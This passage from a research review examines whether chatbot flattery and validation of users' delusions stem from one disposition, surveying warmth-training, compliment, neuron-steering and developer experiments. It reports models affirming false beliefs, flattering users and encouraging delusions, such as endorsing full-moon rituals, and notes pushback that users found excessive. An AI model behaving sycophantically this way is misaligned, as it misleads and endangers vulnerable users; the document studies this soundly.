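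Adding compliments could affect delusion validation more than removing them. Adding them might increase validation just because a model that has called someone brilliant tends to continue in the same tone. Removing them might reduce validation only slightly if other factors also lead the model to confirm what users believe.

Most of the published experiments change something close to flattery rather than flattery itself. The largest of them changed warmth.

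### Training models to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to be warmer, with instructions to keep the content the same. The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

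The original and warm models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Others included a remark about the user's feelings, and some included both. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

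| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 7 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, an increase of about 11 points. But their error rate was also about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user.

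To check that warmth was responsible, not the training itself, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from an 8.6-point drop for Llama-8B on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often.

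However, the study's training targeted warmth rather than praise. Its 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the rewriting instructions, which call for empathy, reassurance, encouragement, validation of the user's feelings and an informal style with plenty of "we". They don't call for compliments, though encouragement can come close. So the study mainly shows that training a model to comfort people also makes it agree with them somewhat more.

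Even that may be too general, because the instructions also tell the model to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 was more soothing when it played either a close friend or a therapist, but endorsed users' interpretations more only when it played the friend. The errors may come from imitating a friend, who often takes your side, rather than from kindness.

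The study also didn't test delusions. The nearest it came was a set of questions about conspiracy theories, on which warm models' error rate was 5.4 points higher. All the questions were single messages with a checkable answer, and none showed a person holding on to a belief despite evidence against it.

### Adding nothing but compliments

A small follow-up experiment tested compliments separately and used simulated delusional users. The researcher had GPT-4o answer 2,500 opening questions from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, then added 250 harmful requests with refusals as the replies so that training wouldn't weaken the model's refusals. The researcher then trained copies of GPT-4o on different versions of these replies.

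In the tests, another model, Grok 3, played a user who became increasingly erratic over ten steps. It followed nine scripts, which the researcher ran 15 times each. A model judge scored how much the chatbot pushed back, went along with the delusions and recommended therapy. The table compares each version with a control model trained on the unaltered replies.

| Version of the training replies | Behaviour with delusional users |
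|---|---|
| Rewritten in a warm tone | Clearly worse |
| Rewritten in a cold tone | Clearly better |
| Unchanged, with a compliment in front | Slightly worse |
| Unchanged, with emojis added | Slightly worse, but well within the margin of error |
| Unchanged, with emojis added despite instructions to be serious or professional | Slightly worse |

The version with compliments seems to be the closest anyone has come to increasing flattery alone. Its training replies differed from the control only in the opening compliment, which the rewriting model could leave out when the subject was too serious. If a single disposition produced both behaviours, this training should make delusion validation clearly worse, yet it had less effect than training for a warm tone.

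Even the slight effect may have little to do with praise. Training the model to use emojis despite instructions to be serious also made it slightly worse, although emojis aren't praise. Perhaps any training towards a gushing or unprofessional style has a similar small effect. The experiment is also too small to measure such differences well, because running a script 15 times makes its result more precise but doesn't add new kinds of delusional user.

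Instructing the model to add compliments had a much larger effect than training it on them. In the training data, each compliment was added before a reply that GPT-4o had written without it, so the model learned to compliment the user and then continue as if it hadn't. A model instructed to compliment the user writes the rest of the reply to fit the compliment.

The researcher offers two explanations for why the trained models got worse. One is that the training brings out a sycophantic persona, of which compliments are only one part. The other is that the training changed only the model's tone, but its own friendly words influence what it writes next. A shared disposition would look like the first explanation. The second is closer to the flywheel effect in Mehta's transcripts, where a chatbot's earlier replies keep a delusion going.

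The experiment can't show whether training changed the model's character or whether the compliments in its replies lead it to confirm delusions, but a simple extension might. One could delete each compliment from a trained model's reply before the model continues. If it still confirms delusions as readily as before, its character has probably changed. If it returns to the level of the control, the compliments were causing the increase. One could also insert compliments into an untrained model's replies and see whether it starts to confirm delusions more often.

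### Doubts about the scores

The researcher worried that the judge in the compliment experiment had mistaken a friendly tone for confirmation of a delusion, so they tried GPT-5, a stronger judge, and got similar results. Spiral-Bench showed a similar trend. But another model judge could make the same mistake, so the researcher and a helper read some of the transcripts themselves.

They found the scores reasonable overall, though the models seemed more alike than different. In one conversation, the user wanted to perform rituals under the full moon and follow whispered guidance. The warm model was enthusiastic, but the control model also told the user that such rituals could be powerful. All the models tended to become less encouraging towards the end, when the user was most distressed.

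Tone was still a problem when people read the transcripts. The two readers scored the emoji model as worse than the control, even though each of its replies seemed to them much the same as the control's with emojis added. The compliment model's replies did seem worse to them.

The same researcher also had trouble reproducing the warmth study's result on false beliefs. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model's answers got worse on about as many questions as they got better. If that is right, the suggestion mostly changed answers at random rather than drawing the model towards the user's view. Some of the questions were also poor. One question is what happens if you open an umbrella indoors, with "bad luck" marked wrong and "you might knock something over" marked right. A model that mentions the superstition as something people say could lose the point without agreeing with the user.

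The researcher could not use the original code or data and acknowledges that the replication itself may be at fault. Ibrahim and colleagues' published version in *Nature* links to both, so others can now check the result. It also includes the cold control for GPT-4o, which the preprint lacked. Failing to reproduce one part of the study on one model doesn't refute results from five, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 4 points of extra agreement.

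### Training models to agree less

Experiments in the opposite direction usually try to reduce agreement, and few test anything like a delusion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a typical example, trains models on multiple-choice questions in which the user says they like a wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and then tests them on other multiple-choice questions with wrong suggestions. Success on this test is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a user who has spent weeks developing a secret theory.

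One exception is *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to resist false claims in the user's question. In one training example, the user insists that an expert panel has classed a group of German Expressionist painters as Impressionists. The researchers used a simple classifier to find the roughly 3% of neurons that best predicted sycophancy and trained only those. One version of the classifier used the model's raw activations, and another used features that a second network had extracted from them.

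The researchers compared this method with two older ones. One trains the model on artificial examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. The other adjusts 48 attention heads, components that carry information between words. They then tested all the resulting models on Syco-Bench, which includes tests for mirroring (how far the model's position follows the user's) and for agreeing with delusional statements. Higher scores are worse on both.

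| Training | Mirroring, 2B | Delusion acceptance, 2B | Mirroring, 9B | Delusion acceptance, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 2.90 | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Artificial examples | −0.36 | 3.52 | 5.22 | 3.55 |
| Attention heads | 4.34 | 2.50 | 3.64 | 2.30 |
| Neurons, from raw activations | 2.35 | 3.35 | 1.51 | 2.20 |
| Neurons, from extracted features | 2.68 | 3.30 | 1.80 | 3.43 |

Mirroring fell in seven of the eight trained models, but delusion acceptance fell in only three and rose in the other five. The artificial examples removed mirroring from the smaller model entirely, yet that model accepted delusional statements more readily. In the larger model, the two ways of choosing neurons reduced mirroring by similar amounts, but one raised delusion acceptance and the other lowered it.

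If these results are reliable, training a model to agree less does not by itself make it respond more safely to delusions. But they may not be very reliable. O'Brien and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and they warn that training so few neurons can easily go too far and make a model forget other things. This may have happened to some of their models. Agreement with users' political views rose in all four models trained on selected neurons, in one case from 50% to 86%, although the paper's text describes a decrease. Such small models may also handle delusional statements poorly for reasons unrelated to pleasing users.

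The experiment also does not test flattery. It trained models to avoid one kind of agreement and measured another, and even these two did not reliably change together. The delusion test includes no long conversations, which O'Brien and colleagues name as a gap in their work.

A clear fall in delusion acceptance would also need checking, because the model might simply have become more likely to reject any claim. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that steering against sycophancy can suppress agreement with true statements as well. A fair test should therefore include users who are right, such as someone who says that a colleague is reading their email and has evidence.

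### Changing what a model assumes about the user

If praise and agreement have separate directions but a common cause, researchers would need to change that cause. One possible cause is the model's prediction of what the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tried to change this prediction directly in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*.

They had models rate each user message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user was seeking validation, emotional support or information, and whether the user was right. They then looked for directions in two Llama models' activations that predicted these ratings. Unlike Vennemeyer and colleagues, who compared replies, they read the activations from the user's message, where the model's assumptions about the user should appear.

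Steering models towards the assumption that the user wanted support or validation generally produced more emotional validation and more indirect advice. Steering them towards the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help reduced emotional validation and slightly reduced premise acceptance. Unexpectedly, steering them towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made them more indirect.

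Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on how often models accepted a wrong trivia answer or a false belief about cancer treatment. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge to correct the user, which changing their assumptions could not supply. So a model's guess about what a user wants does seem to influence several social behaviours at once, but not agreement in general. Those behaviours may also depend on more than one guess. Emotional validation was mostly associated with the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, while premise acceptance was associated with the assumption that the user was right.

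The team also applied the ratings to eight long transcripts from six of the people in Moore's collection. The assumptions linked to sycophancy scored higher than the others. Their scores also rose during the conversations when GPT-4o and Gemini did the rating. Llama-70B's scores for both kinds fell, perhaps because it handles long texts poorly. A rise could be accurate, since someone who has come to treat a chatbot as a companion probably does want companionship from it.

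Cheng and colleagues did not test the steered models on delusional conversations or measure praise separately, but their method could be used for both. If reducing the models' assumption that users want validation lowered both praise and delusion validation, that would be good evidence for a common cause.

### OpenAI's training against delusion validation

Developers have also worked directly on how models respond to delusions, which makes it possible to test whether changing those responses also changes flattery. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, intended to improve its responses to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI trained the model to recognise distress, avoid affirming ungrounded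 beliefs, calm the conversation and point users towards professional care.

In OpenAI's example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges that he is scared, then tells him, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Comforting him while rejecting the belief is similar to what psychiatrists advise.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

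| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use, estimated | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The rise from 27% to 92% overstates the improvement because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly. A new model would probably do better on such cases even without special training. A reply could also count as undesired without confirming a delusion, if it broke another of OpenAI's rules for these conversations. The figures therefore don't show how much delusion validation itself fell.

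OpenAI reports no measure of flattery before or after the update. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October models on 13 kinds of disallowed content, as well as on attempts to get around the rules, harmful images and factual errors, but not on sycophancy.

The update would have made a good experiment, because it was aimed at a few behaviours and the two versions were only seven weeks apart. The scores for mental health and emotional reliance rose steeply, while most of the others in OpenAI's addendum changed much less. The rate of factual errors rose slightly, from 49% to 52%, so the model did not improve at everything. If ordinary users had also received fewer undeserved compliments in October than in August, that would have supported a shared disposition.

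OpenAI could have checked this with Spiral-Bench, the test that Kirgis and colleagues adapted for their audit. Testing for praise in ordinary conversations, such as requests for feedback on a poem, would have been even better, because training a model to be careful when someone seems unwell might reduce its compliments to that person without changing how it treats anyone else.

In another post, OpenAI says GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gives over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. But the post gives no figure for the drop in sycophancy, and it compares two different models.

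### What Anthropic measured

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. In its tests, one Claude model played a user across dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcript.

The two scores fell by similar amounts, as one would expect if they shared a disposition. But these were new models, and Anthropic had been working on both problems, so the parallel fall could have the same explanation as OpenAI's improvements between GPT-4o and GPT-5. "Sycophancy" here means telling people what they want to hear, which includes giving up correct positions as well as flattery, so encouraging a delusion could also count as sycophancy.

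The results were different in a harder test, in which Anthropic had the new models continue real conversations with older Claude models as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back. Users sometimes found the pushback excessive, and Anthropic says it reduced this tendency in Opus. The figures are low partly because Anthropic did not select conversations in which the older model behaved badly, so some may have needed little correction.

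This test suggests that a model can do well in conversations it starts and still follow a sycophantic one that is already under way. The conversations were not specifically about delusions, and the results give no separate figure for flattery.

Anthropic came closer to a targeted experiment. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was also more likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18%, against 9% when the user did not). Anthropic therefore created artificial relationship conversations in which users objected to Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

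Training models not to take sides in a quarrel may have reduced flattery about something unrelated. Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and sycophancy also fell in other kinds of guidance. In one conversation, a user wanted Claude to praise their writing and then estimate their intelligence from it. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, flattered the user excessively, while Mythos Preview declined to estimate their intelligence.

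Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because many other things changed between the models and it had no version of Opus 4.7 without the relationship examples. The report also gives no results for delusional users. The highest rate of sycophancy, 38%, was in conversations about spirituality, which is probably the report's closest topic to the mystical beliefs in Moore's transcripts. Anthropic trained on relationships instead because they accounted for more sycophantic conversations overall.

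### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that reduces only a chat model's flattery and then tests the model on delusional users. Among the closest attempts, O'Brien and colleagues trained against agreement rather than flattery, and the compliment experiment increased flattery instead of reducing it. Lu and colleagues limited a model's activations to keep it in its usual character as an assistant, which affects much more than praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered praise separately, but tested the effect on sums and facts.

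The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take ordinary conversations in which a chatbot overpraises people's work, remove the undeserved compliments and change nothing else. They would train one copy of a model on the edited replies and another on the originals. Both copies would then talk at length with simulated users who have persecutory delusions. Researchers would remove any compliments from these new replies before judges scored them for confirming the delusion, so that tone could not affect the score.

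Researchers could train a third copy of the model on replies that reject delusions but praise people as before, then ask it for feedback on poems. If training against flattery also reduced delusion validation, and training against delusion validation also reduced flattery, that would be strong evidence of a shared disposition. If each kind of training changed only the behaviour it targeted, developers would have to treat the two as separate problems.
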